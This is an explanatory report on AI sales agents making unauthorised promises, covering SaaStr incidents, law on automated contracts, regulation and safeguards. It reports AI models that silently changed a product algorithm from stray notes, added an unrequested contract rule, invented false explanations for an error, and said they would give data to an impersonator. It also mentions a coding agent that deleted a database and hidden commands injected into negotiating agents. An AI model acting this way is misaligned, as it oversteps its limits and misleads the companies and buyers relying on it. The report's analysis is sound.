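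Permission to read data can be just as broad. Lerutte once asked a SaaStr agent whether it could resend the codes that conference attendees use for networking. It said it could if she gave it the database. According to SaaStr's *Tragedy Apps, Database Deletions, AI PR Pitches I Block on Sight* (2026), she then asked what would happen if someone pretended to work at Lovable, a software company, and requested everyone's codes. The agent replied that it would hand them over because the person looked like a Lovable employee. The question was hypothetical, but with the database and an email account, the agent would have had the technical permission to send the codes.

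### An employee's name on an agent's email

HubSpot's customers can have the agent send emails from the address of the employee responsible for the contact, if that employee has first ticked a box allowing it. If nobody is responsible for the contact, the email comes from a substitute whom the customer has chosen in advance.

Qualified, which makes the software behind SaaStr's Amelia AI, also lets an agent send emails in a salesperson's name. The software picks the sender once, when a lead joins a campaign (Lewis, 2025, *Email sender setup*). If Anna is responsible for the lead at that point and hands it to Ben after the first email, the rest of the campaign still goes out under Anna's name. Ben could be negotiating one price while the agent mentions another, and the buyer would have good reason to think two employees disagreed.

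A familiar name makes a promise easier to believe, whatever legal weight the company email address carries. However, Anna can't check an email she hasn't seen.

### How a guess becomes a fact in the CRM

Salespeople write CRM notes quickly, for colleagues who can ask what they meant. "15% ok?" might record a buyer's request, a manager's approval or a question the salesperson meant to raise. A language model that has to write an email from that note may pick the most likely meaning without asking.

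Outdated records can also lead an agent to offer terms that no longer apply. HubSpot's agent uses notes, calls and meetings from the past year, so it can still draw on a discount that ended ten months ago. Microsoft lets the manager of its Sales Development agent test changes to the agent's guidelines before applying them, but a newly uploaded document takes effect immediately, without a test. If someone uploads last year's sponsorship brochure by mistake, the company may not notice until a prospect asks for last year's benefits.

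Agents also write to the records they read. When Microsoft's Sales Development agent judges from a reply that a prospect is interested, it changes the lead's status to "qualified" and assigns the lead to its manager. It does this as soon as the reply arrives, even if the prospect has copied in a colleague and asked them a question. If the reply was "This looks useful. Priya, do we have any budget left?", the CRM could list a qualified lead before Priya has answered. Microsoft saves the emails too, so a careful reader could check, but another agent that selects leads by status would get the word "qualified" without the question to Priya.

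With this sharing, a wrong record shapes every later message that draws on it. Salesforce presents the sharing as an advantage because each interaction makes the next one "smarter", which is true when the record is accurate. Someone who looked at a wrong record might correct it. But SaaStr's agents added roughly 21 million records to Salesforce in about 30 days, or eight a second, and neither Lemkin nor Lerutte had logged in during the week when Salesforce warned them about the storage. Most of those records were probably routine, such as logs of opened emails, and SaaStr had just moved its marketing data into the system. A reviewer would still have to find the unusual records among the rest before reading them.

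### Several agents writing to one person

SaaStr's AI SDRs share one CRM, but it contains only what someone has saved there. SaaStr doesn't log every email in Salesforce, so Lerutte also gave the renewal agent access to her Gmail account. If she had promised a sponsor a better booth in an unlogged email, an agent without that access would have no record of the promise.

chiefmartec's *Close encounters with zombie martech automations and AI agents* describes this from the recipient's side. The blog's author downloaded a report from a marketing software company and within minutes got a well-informed email from a sales representative. The author replied, explained that a sale was unlikely and heard nothing. A couple of hours later the same representative's name appeared on a standard invitation to a demonstration, unrelated to the report. A week after that came a generous offer with the wrong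 company's name in the first paragraph.

The author guesses that an AI SDR wrote the first email, that the representative never saw the reply, and that a separate automated system sent the rest. This explanation fits the events, but an outsider can't confirm it, and a careless employee with two email templates could have produced similar emails.

Companies that sell fixes for these problems have collected more stories, which are weaker evidence. In AiSDR's *5 Spooky AI SDR Nightmares Haunting Sales Teams in 2025*, one founder recalls an agent that sent a marketing executive 14 nearly identical invitations in two days because it treated each reply as a new conversation. A sales director at TSL Australia describes cold emails sent to companies TSL had served for years, and says one large customer left. LeanData's *GTM Connected*, a webinar that promotes the company's software for assigning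 leads, warns that AI SDRs often can't tell whether a contact is already a customer.

As a partial safeguard, HubSpot's automatic enrolment skips anyone who is already receiving another email series or has an open or completed deal. But the company still warns customers not to set up the same automation in two places, because contacts would get duplicate emails.

Two agents can also create an unauthorised commitment without either one breaking a rule. Suppose the warehouse-scanner company lets each of its agents give up to 10 per cent off, and intends that to be the most any one buyer gets. One agent emails a buyer a 10 per cent discount for ordering early, and another emails the same buyer a 10 per cent discount for loyalty. The buyer can reasonably expect to receive both discounts.

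### How a request for a call becomes a place on a panel

In this invented example, the warehouse-scanner company's outbound agent writes to the operations director of a packaging firm. She replies, "Yes, I'd be interested in speaking. Could we do conference week?" She means a phone call about scanners, and nobody at the scanner company has offered her a place on a panel.

| Step | Information used | Action | Missing check |
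|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outbound agent | Her email | Saves the note "Interested in speaking, conference week" | Nobody compares the note with the email, and the note has no link to it |
| 2. Event-planning agent | The note | Changes her speaker status to "agreed" | The CRM accepts "agreed" without the name of anyone on the programme team |
| 3. Website agent | The status | Adds her to the Thursday panel on the public agenda | No person approves changes to the agenda |
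| 4. Email tool | The agenda | Sends her "We're delighted to confirm your place on Thursday's panel" | The tool checks her address, but not whether anyone approved the place |

The outbound agent's note repeats her words, so an accuracy check on the note alone might pass it. The error comes from what the note leaves out. At the second step, the event-planning agent turns an interest into an agreement, and makes the agreement about a panel. An employee could still correct this by changing one field, and nobody outside the company would know.

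The mistake becomes a commitment when it reaches someone outside the company. The director now has a confirmation in writing and can see her name on the website. She is surprised but pleased, tells her chief executive and books a hotel. To correct the error, the scanner company has to withdraw an invitation from someone it hopes to sell to.

The email tool at the last step can send an unauthorised commitment without using a language model. Ordinary code that emails everyone on the agenda would work as its programmer intended and still confirm a place that nobody had offered. A fixed rule prevents unauthorised promises only if the record it relies on is correct.

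The error is also hard to detect afterwards. An employee who wonders about the panel can find a note, a status and an agenda entry in the CRM that all agree. All three come from one sentence in one email, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the employee then corrects only the note, the agenda stays wrong.

### Unrequested changes at SaaStr

No public account describes a chain quite like this one from start to finish. SaaStr has reported incidents from 2026 in which software took unauthorised actions inside the company, based on a guess about what the company wanted, but none involved a promise to a customer.

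In *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte*, Lemkin recounts connecting Claude to Google Drive to fetch a document. The attempt failed, and he forgot to disconnect Claude from Google Drive. He and Lerutte had also connected Claude to Replit, which SaaStr uses to build its own software. Fable, the Claude model in use, found a file called "Jason's Gems", which held Lemkin's rough thoughts about a product that matches chief executives with sales leaders. It treated these thoughts as requests and changed the product's main scoring algorithm without mentioning it. Lemkin found out only because Replit later displayed a message about a conflict with the file.

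The model couldn't have changed the product with access to Google Drive alone, or read the notes with access to Replit alone. Someone who approved each connection separately could easily have missed what the two allowed together. As with the note about the packaging director, the model treated a tentative thought as a decision. Lemkin adds that he may eventually want some of the changes, and that an eager new employee might have done the same. His account is partly a reconstruction, because he had to rely on Claude's statement that no record of the session existed.

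In the same week, Fable added a rule that nobody had asked for to the software that handles SaaStr's contracts. SaaStr's agent 10K runs that process, from writing the contract to sending the invoice. The rule skipped documents that might be confidentiality agreements or otherwise not binding, but everything SaaStr signs through that system is a sales contract. The software then skipped a real deal because the title didn't include "SaaStr AI Annual", although the items in the contract were for that event. Lemkin noticed when the usual email about a closed deal didn't arrive. When Lerutte asked for evidence that SaaStr signed many other kinds of document, Fable admitted that it had never seen one.

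This is almost the reverse of an unauthorised promise. SaaStr had a real contract, and its software treated it as though it might not count. A company in that position could fail to deliver what a customer had signed for because its staff had no record that they needed to prepare it. Lemkin doesn't mention any harm to the customer. The incident also shows how a model's guess can become a fixed rule that ordinary code then applies to every contract.

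A few weeks before its May conference, SaaStr found an error in its published list of the ten best sessions. An agent ranks the sessions using data from Bizzabo, the company's event software. After SaaStr added about 20 speakers, the agent retrieved only 50 sessions and missed the newer ones, including a popular one by Lerutte. When she and Lemkin asked why, the agent's replies attributed the error to the Bizzabo connection and suggested that they must have requested a filter. SaaStr reports that neither explanation was true. It quotes the agent's replies to further questions, which stated that it had no "clear audit trail" for the change and had been "constructing a theory".

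A conventional program that requested only the first 50 results would also have missed the session, so the omission is weak evidence of a problem specific to language models, although SaaStr calls it laziness and considers it a new kind of failure. The invented explanations are more characteristic of language models, and they made the fault harder to find. Lerutte's session was SaaStr's own, so dropping it broke no promise to an outsider. If it had belonged to a sponsor with a contractual place on the list, SaaStr would have breached the contract without anyone deciding to.

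The incidents don't show how often such errors happen, because SaaStr learned of them from a stray message, a missing email and a missing name. After the first two, Lemkin disconnected Claude from Google Drive and Replit and went back to copying text between Claude and Replit by hand, which is slow but means a person handles the text before it changes anything.

### More emails, more promises

Sending more emails produces more unauthorised promises even if the error rate stays the same. If one message in 10,000 contained such a promise, the 7,000 emails a month that SaaStr's staff used to send would contain about eight a year on average. The 70,000 a month that its AI agents send would contain about 84. To make no more of these promises than the staff did, the agents would need an error rate one-tenth of the staff's.

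The rate is an assumption, since SaaStr doesn't publish one for its agents or its former staff. In Tannenbaum's website trial, the GPT-5.2 agent made three unauthorised offers, or very roughly one per 2,000 messages. At that rate, 70,000 emails would contain 35 such offers. But shoppers in a chat window ask about prices and discounts, which most cold emails never get to, so the true rate for outbound email may be much lower.

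Speed matters as well as the monthly total. HubSpot limits its prospecting agent to 1,000 emails a day, which at the assumed rate means one unauthorised promise every ten days. SaaStr estimates that 10K, left unrestricted, would email all 500,000 names on its list in 90 minutes. That would produce about 50 unauthorised promises, probably before any recipient had written back to ask about one.

Reading a random sample of the emails would rarely reveal the problem. An employee who spent a full working day reading 1,000 of the month's 70,000 emails would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the seven promises.

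## When the company is bound by what its AI agent promised

Courts have not yet settled when an AI sales agent's unauthorised promise binds its deployer, but older rules on contracts, agency and careless statements cover much of the ground. To hold the company to the promise, a recipient generally has to establish four points:

1. The message was a definite offer.
2. The message counts as the company's own.
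3. The recipient reasonably believed that the company had authorised the offer.
4. The recipient accepted and gave something in return, or relied on the promise and lost by it.

The company can contest each point, and its best objections usually concern the third. The details differ between countries and between US states.

### A definite offer

Courts ask what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood. "Sponsor us for $25,000 and you'll have 20 minutes on the main stage on Thursday" gives the benefit, the day and the price, so the recipient only has to say yes. "We'd love to get you on stage" leaves all of that open, and a judge would have to make up the terms to enforce it.

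The company can reply that it was only inviting the recipient to negotiate. Courts usually read advertisements that way, partly because a seller with ten machines can't intend to owe one to every reader. The same reasoning would help a company whose bulk email offered a single panel place to 1,000 people. But an AI SDR writes a separate email to each person, often mentioning their job and employer. Someone who can't see the other 999 emails has good reason to think they can accept the offer.

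### Whether the message is the company's own

In the United States, a company has only a weak objection if it argues that no employee wrote, read or approved the email. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the Act, what a person's software does counts as that person's own act, so a message the software sends belongs to that person. For example, a computer that automatically reorders stock when supplies run low places the order for its owner, even if the owner doesn't know about it at the time.

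The Act is also the source of Connecticut's rule that two companies' software can form a contract without any person knowing. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* contains the same rule. Software can also form a contract with a person, and the buyer who answers an AI SDR is usually a person.

The drafters were thinking of software that followed preset rules. They expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. A company could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a language model that offers a discount nobody programmed. The argument isn't hopeless, but it is weakened by the fact that the company chose the software, connected it to a mailbox and hoped to profit from its emails.

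The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar position in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under article 7, two parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. For an AI SDR, these mostly point to the deployer, not the software supplier. The deployer can't disown an action solely because the result was unexpected. The Model Law is a template for national legislation, with legal force only in countries that enact it.

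Both texts settle only whose message it is and leave its legal effect to ordinary contract law. A company can therefore accept that the email was its own and still argue that the recipient should not have believed it.

### Whether the recipient could reasonably believe the offer

For a human salesperson, the question would be one of apparent authority, but that doctrine fits software only by analogy.

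Hinojosa argues that courts can apply the doctrine to chatbots anyway, because a company that gives a chatbot its brand and an official role has led customers to trust the chatbot. The company is also better placed than its customers to prevent errors. Hinojosa responds to the objection that such liability would discourage companies from trying new technology by arguing that customers shouldn't have to subsidise the experiment.

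A court could instead treat the software as a tool, which makes its message the company's own statement. That might be harder on the company, because it couldn't argue that the tool exceeded its authority, as it could with an employee. For example, if a shop's till prints the wrong price, the shop has to argue that the price was a mistake and that the customer knew it was.

The two approaches will often lead to the same result, because both depend on what the recipient could sensibly think. Suppose an AI SDR answers a question about battery life by offering exclusive distribution rights for five years. A careful buyer would check that offer with someone senior, whether they thought it came from a junior employee or a computer.

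The company may also point to a notice that its AI agent cannot make binding promises. *AI Concierge Services*, a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis about bots that book travel, explains that such notices are relevant but may not decide the matter, since the design of the service and what the company told the customer can count too. A warning to check everything is less convincing if the company advertises a service that needs no checking. Hinojosa would give standard disclaimers little weight. In business selling, a specific notice beside the promise ("Only our programme committee can confirm speakers") ought to count for much more than a footer saying that AI can make mistakes, because it tells the buyer which part of the email to doubt.

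### Mistakes that the buyer noticed

Even a clear offer may not bind the company if it contains a mistake that the buyer knew about. In a 1939 English case, *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, sellers had put the wrong price in an offer, and the judge found that the buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant that price. This rule would protect a car dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a large SUV for one dollar. It would help BMW Toronto much less, because its customer received a believable figure.

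The leading ruling on mistakes in automated deals is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed many of the orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, which left fewer orders on its own exchange. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay what they had borrowed and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

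That price came from a trading program belonging to B2C2. Its designer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few other orders to calculate a price from. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold ether worth about 12 bitcoin for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A majority of the five judges held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. The two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, but not about a term of the contract, because both programs had done what their designers intended. To decide what B2C2 "knew" about trades that no person had seen, the judges considered the programmer's state of mind, because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether, at any time from when he wrote it until the trades took place,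 he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They concluded that he had set the price mainly to protect B2C2.

One judge disagreed, reasoning that anyone who looked at the trades would have known at once that something fundamental had gone wrong. B2C2's own director had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The judge would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had relied on them in the meantime.

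This decision is by Singapore's highest court, so it carries weight there and may persuade judges elsewhere. Its test is hard to apply to language models because nobody programs the particular promises they make. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises this problem and the question of whose state of mind should count. The problem is smaller when a person reads the AI agent's email before accepting, because a court can ask what that person knew.

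The distinction between a term and a background fact could matter more in everyday selling. The Singapore judges relied on an English ruling that held a company to a settlement it had miscalculated, even though the other side had spotted the error. The settlement stood because the mistake was in a date used for the calculation, which was not a term of the deal. Suppose an AI agent misclassifies a bank as a charity and offers it 20 per cent off. The mistake is about the customer, not the size of the discount, so on this reasoning the bank might keep the discount even if it guessed what had happened, provided it hadn't caused the confusion.

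UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule, article 8, that is more favourable to the deployer. The recipient can't rely on an automated action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the recipient knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The first condition becomes harder to meet as errors by AI agents become better known. A company that deploys a language model in 2026 can hardly claim that an invented discount was unforeseeable, although it might still claim this about a far more extreme offer, such as giving away its warehouse.

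### Payment, reliance and the Air Canada case

A promise usually becomes a contract only if the recipient gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A sponsor's fee counts. A recipient who gave nothing may still have a claim in the United States under promissory estoppel. It lets a court enforce a promise if the company should have expected the recipient to act on it, the recipient did so, and it would be unjust to leave them with the loss. English courts mostly allow promissory estoppel as a defence, not as grounds for a claim.

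A claim for negligent misrepresentation does not require a contract. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) lists what a claimant must prove: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for a refund within days. The flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but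 the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

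The case is famous partly because the airline's argument was so bad, but it is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that its ruling was not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. It also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers did not decide whether they would have protected it. In an email titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent to a legal discussion list, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

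The ruling also concerned a false statement about an existing policy. A promise of a panel place is about the future, so the recipient would have to point to something in the email that was untrue when the agent wrote it, such as "I'm holding the last place for you" when nobody was holding it. The compensation may also be smaller, because it aims to put the claimant where they would have been without the false statement. For a disappointed speaker, that means the cost of the flight and hotel, not the value of giving the talk. Moffatt received more than this might suggest, because the tribunal awarded the difference between the two fares, as the chatbot had described.

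### Rulings since 2024

No later ruling seems to have replaced *Moffatt* as the usual starting point. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) still used the Canadian case to introduce the question to South African readers. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies. This describes a trend more than a settled rule.

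CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes two American cases that bear indirectly on the subject. In one, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a supplier of personnel software, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The ruling suggests that American judges may extend agency law to software, but it did not decide the claims, and the case did not involve promises. The other case concerns Amazon and a shopping agent, and is more relevant to buyers that use AI.

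The lack of rulings is unsurprising, because a disputed discount is often worth less than a lawsuit would cost, and companies that hope to do business again have good reason to settle privately.

### What changes when both sides are businesses

Businesses can agree in advance on how they will make promises to each other. For example, a seller's terms may provide that only a signed order form creates an obligation. If the buyer has accepted those terms, a price of $350 quoted in an AI agent's email is only part of the negotiation. In the US, the Uniform Commercial Code also generally requires a signed record for goods priced at $500 or more. An email can meet this requirement, because a typed name counts as a signature if the sender intended it as one. Lawyers could dispute whether a company intends to sign when its software automatically adds "Anna, Events Team" to 3,000 emails.

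An entire-agreement clause, like the one in SaaStr's sponsor terms, replaces promises made before the contract, but it doesn't cover later ones, such as an AI agent agreeing a month afterwards to give the sponsor a better booth. For those, the company needs a clause limiting who may change the contract and how. The UK Supreme Court upheld a clause requiring signed written changes in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), but many US courts let the parties' later conduct override such a clause. A seller who moves the booth as promised would find it harder to justify refusing the other benefits promised in the same email.

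Clauses like these work better against companies than against consumers. Low, replying to Hedley, wondered whether Air Canada's defence rested on an entire-agreement clause and whether the clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. A court would have less sympathy for a company that signed the same clause after its lawyers had read it.

Courts also expect business buyers to know what is normal in their trade. An experienced conference sponsor may know that a committee chooses the speakers, and so have less reason to believe an AI agent that offers a main-stage talk. Trade practice can also help the buyer, because the offer looks ordinary if sponsors in that industry routinely pay for stage time. SaaStr's old $350,000 package with a speaking slot would be useful evidence for a sponsor who claimed to have believed a similar offer.

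### Four versions of one speaking offer

Suppose the warehouse-scanner company's AI agent offers a forklift manufacturer a speaking slot at its yearly conference. Nobody has authorised the offer, and the two companies have no earlier contract.

| Version | What the AI agent writes | What the forklift manufacturer does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "We'd love to find you a speaking slot this year." | Books a hotel for $600 | Not binding |
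| Free | "You have 20 minutes on the main stage at 2 p.m. on Thursday, at no charge." | Accepts and spends $3,000 on travel and slides | Uncertain; it may recover its costs |
| Paid | "Sponsor us for $25,000 and you'll have 20 minutes on the main stage at 2 p.m. on Thursday." | Accepts and pays | Probably binding |
| Paid, with a warning | The same offer, but the manufacturer knows that an AI wrote it and that the committee must approve speakers | Accepts and pays | Probably no right to the talk, but a good case for a refund |

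The vague offer fails on the first point because it gives no day, length or stage. A reader who books a hotel based on "we'd love to" is mostly at fault.

The free offer is a harder case because it looks like a gift. The manufacturer's promise to give a talk could still count as something in return, since the talk would be for the scanner company's audience. If a US court disagreed, the manufacturer could try to recover its $3,000 through promissory estoppel. The weakest point in the manufacturer's case is that a sensible reader might have found it odd to be offered a free main-stage slot without applying.

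The manufacturer can rely on the paid offer because it is definite, came from the company's own mailbox, and has a price that makes it look like a standard package. A judge would be unlikely to order the conference to provide the talk, so the manufacturer would get damages. If the same sponsorship without a talk normally sells for $15,000, the claim would be worth about $10,000. The manufacturer might instead cancel the whole deal and recover its $25,000. Its position would be much weaker if it had signed an order form that left out the talk and replaced all earlier promises.

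In the fourth version, the manufacturer knows that an AI wrote the email and that the committee must approve speakers. Knowing that an AI wrote it makes little difference by itself. Rivers thought it irrelevant whether Air Canada's information came from a chatbot or a fixed web page, and companies use AI agents so that people will act on what they write. The claim to the talk fails because the manufacturer knew about the committee's approval, and it would also fail if Anna from the events team had typed the email herself. The scanner company would still find it hard to justify keeping the $25,000, because the manufacturer offered it for a sponsorship that included a talk.

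### When the buyer is an AI agent too

Some large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use AI negotiators that agree binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). If the forklift manufacturer used one, its software and the scanner company's could form a contract under the US Act without anyone at either company knowing. Each company would be responsible for its own agent's messages.

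It is hard to assess what the buyer reasonably believed when its AI agent accepted the offer and no person there had formed a belief about it. For example, the agent might have retrieved the conference's public rule that sponsors never get speaking slots, then accepted the offer anyway. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a company's state of mind in such cases but decided to leave the matter to the courts. Under *Quoine*, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, but the programmer has probably never heard of the conference. It would make more sense to ask what a reasonable company would have realised with the information its agent had, because otherwise a company could avoid knowing things by having software read them.

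Deliberate tricks are easier to judge. The same PYMNTS article describes research led by MIT Sloan professor Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One successful entrant, "Inject+Voss", used hidden commands to make opposing agents reveal their private positions. A buyer that set up its agent to extract discounts with such commands would have a weak case even under *Quoine*, because the majority considered whether the programmer meant to exploit the other side's mistakes.

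Companies that trade with each other regularly can settle these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this purpose, although the European Law Institute has not adopted them. Under these clauses, each company accepts the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft offers several exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". In one, the company whose system produced the outcome is not bound. Another lets that company object promptly, after which both sides review the action and may agree to drop it. A third frees the company only if it gives prompt notice.

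The choice of definition matters as much as the choice of exception. One definition covers anything outside the limits written in the contract, and another covers anything outside the limits the user set in its own software. If the scanner company caps discounts at 10 per cent in its private settings and its agent gives 25, the company could withdraw under the second definition, even though the buyer couldn't see the cap. It would be fairer to the buyer to use the limits in the contract and require prompt notice. None of this helps the recipient of a cold email, who has no contract with the sender.

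A buyer's AI agent may also lack permission to use the seller's website. CPI reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts, which it had been doing with the users' permission but not Amazon's. By June the case had reached an appeals court. If the ruling stands, sellers could keep buyers' agents out of password-protected ordering systems.

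### Regulators' positions

Regulators and legislators have mostly attacked the excuse that the AI did it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when companies blamed an AI system for escaping human control, records later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. He wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers.

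These remarks are not law, as Brinsa, who writes for a consultancy's blog, acknowledges. They also fit unauthorised commitments rather badly, because an AI agent that promises a forbidden discount has not done what it was told. Brinsa gives the example of PocketOS, a small software company whose coding agent deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written rules, but it used access that the company's systems had left open to it. A sales agent with a mailbox is in much the same position, and the company is responsible for the agent's access to the mailbox even if it isn't responsible for the agent's decision to make the promise.

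Ferguson has also been reluctant to blame suppliers for everything their customers do. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake reviews, because the service also had lawful uses. On the same day, he supported the case against DoNotPay for deceptive claims about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

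According to CPI, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, AB 316, prevents a defendant that built, adapted or used an AI system from defending itself by blaming the system. The recipient of an AI agent's promise still has to establish that the promise was binding or that the company was careless.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. BMW Toronto's customer would have learned from such a notice that "Quinn" was software, but not whether Quinn had authority to buy his car. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves disclosure duties to other legislation, so a country could adopt it without requiring any notice.

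### How the deployer, its supplier and its insurer share the loss

The recipient normally claims against the deployer, which may then try to recover from the company that supplied the AI agent. CPI notes that contracts between deployers and suppliers don't bind consumers or regulators. They don't bind a business buyer who never signed them either, so the deployer can't rely on them to redirect the buyer's claim to the supplier.

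The supplier can plausibly blame the deployer's vague instructions or an old brochure in the CRM, and the deployer can plausibly blame the model. Morgan Lewis advises the parties to state who is responsible for particular errors, such as outdated information, misread instructions and changes made without approval. They should also agree who handles claims and who keeps the records. Without a log of what the model received, neither side may be able to prove what caused the error. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) imagines a similar dispute after a company's purchasing agent illegally agrees a maximum price with other buyers' agents.

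A supplier may agree to an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, but a cap often limits what it pays. The cap leaves a company most exposed when the same error is repeated to many buyers, which is the kind of error AI agents are most likely to make. Suppose the scanner company pays its supplier $12,000 a year, and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. One failed sponsorship might cost the company $10,000 in damages, which is under the cap. Ten caused by the same fault would cost $100,000, and the supplier would owe at most $12,000.

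Insurance may not cover small losses. A policy with a $10,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the company pays itself, would contribute nothing to a single $10,000 claim, or to one the size of Air Canada's C$812. Cover can also depend on the legal basis of the claim, because liability policies often cover careless statements but exclude obligations that a company took on by contract. An insurer might therefore pay for a chatbot that misdescribed the refund policy but not for one that agreed to a discount, even if both errors cost the company the same amount. Before relying on its cover, a company would need to ask the insurer how the policy treats a promise that no employee made, and whether ten identical promises count as one claim or ten.

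## Preventing, catching and correcting unauthorised promises

Insurance and supplier contracts help a company only after an unauthorised promise has cost it money. Before that, it can restrict what its AI agent writes, check messages before they are sent, or search sent messages for unauthorised promises. Each method misses some, so a company needs more than one.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
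|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Many ordinary mistakes, including some that nobody could define in code | Cases in which the model ignores or misreads the instruction | Weeks of rewriting and testing |
| Fixed rules | Anything code can recognise, such as a code for more than 10 per cent off | Promises in unexpected words | Programming, and good messages blocked by mistake |
| Looked-up prices and availability | Invented or outdated figures | Errors in the database | Keeping the database correct |
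| Narrower sending rights | Actions such as publishing an agenda | Promises in the emails the agent may still send | Staff time for the tasks the agent loses |
| Approval steps | Promises that the approver recognises as wrong | Promises that look harmless | Staff time and slower replies |
| Review after sending | Repeats of the same error | The first message, which the recipient already has | Staff time |

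### The work behind written instructions

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a limit written into a prompt a "Pretty Please" request and recommends using a hard mechanism wherever one exists. Prompt instructions are still useful because anyone can add one in a minute, and some limits are difficult to express in code, such as a rule against implying that a talk is likely.

Getting an instruction to work can take weeks. According to SaaStr's *I Want to Roll Out an AI SDR. How Do I Start?*, the company needed 47 rounds of changes and 30 days of daily tuning to stop its AI from being too aggressive on pricing. A supplier's update can then undo this work. SaaStr's *A Great Year With Our 20 AI Agents But a Rough Week* describes a software update that, without warning, stopped the company's prompts from working. A company should therefore rerun its tests after the supplier's changes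 as well as its own.

Too many rules can also ruin an agent that worked. SaaStr runs a free tool that grades start-ups' pitch decks, and it added a rule each time the tool misread one. SaaStr's *We Added Too Many Guardrails and Broke Our Own Agent* (2026) reports that by the fourteenth rule the tool treated almost every deck as ambiguous, and it gave an F to 53 per cent of the recent decks it managed to grade. A sales agent with too many restrictions might similarly answer every question about price by suggesting a meeting. These buyers tend to leave without complaining, so a company that counts only bad promises won't notice it is losing them and may keep adding rules.

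### Fixed rules and a second model

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared three safeguards on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. In 24 tasks the agent had to refuse a request that broke the airline's policy, and in 26 it had to make a legitimate change. At first, the agents had only written instructions. Kang and colleagues then added fixed code that checked the details of each change before it took effect. In a third version, they replaced the code with a second copy of the model, which read the whole conversation and worked through a checklist. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts:

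| Agent's model | Instructions only | With fixed code | With a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

The fixed code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked legitimate changes. It couldn't read the conversation, so it couldn't check whether a customer had confirmed a booking. With the second model, all three agents refused every forbidden request on every attempt. But the benefit didn't fully carry over to other subjects. Of 88 telecom tasks that called for a refusal, GPT-5.4 got nine right on every attempt with the second model and eight without it.

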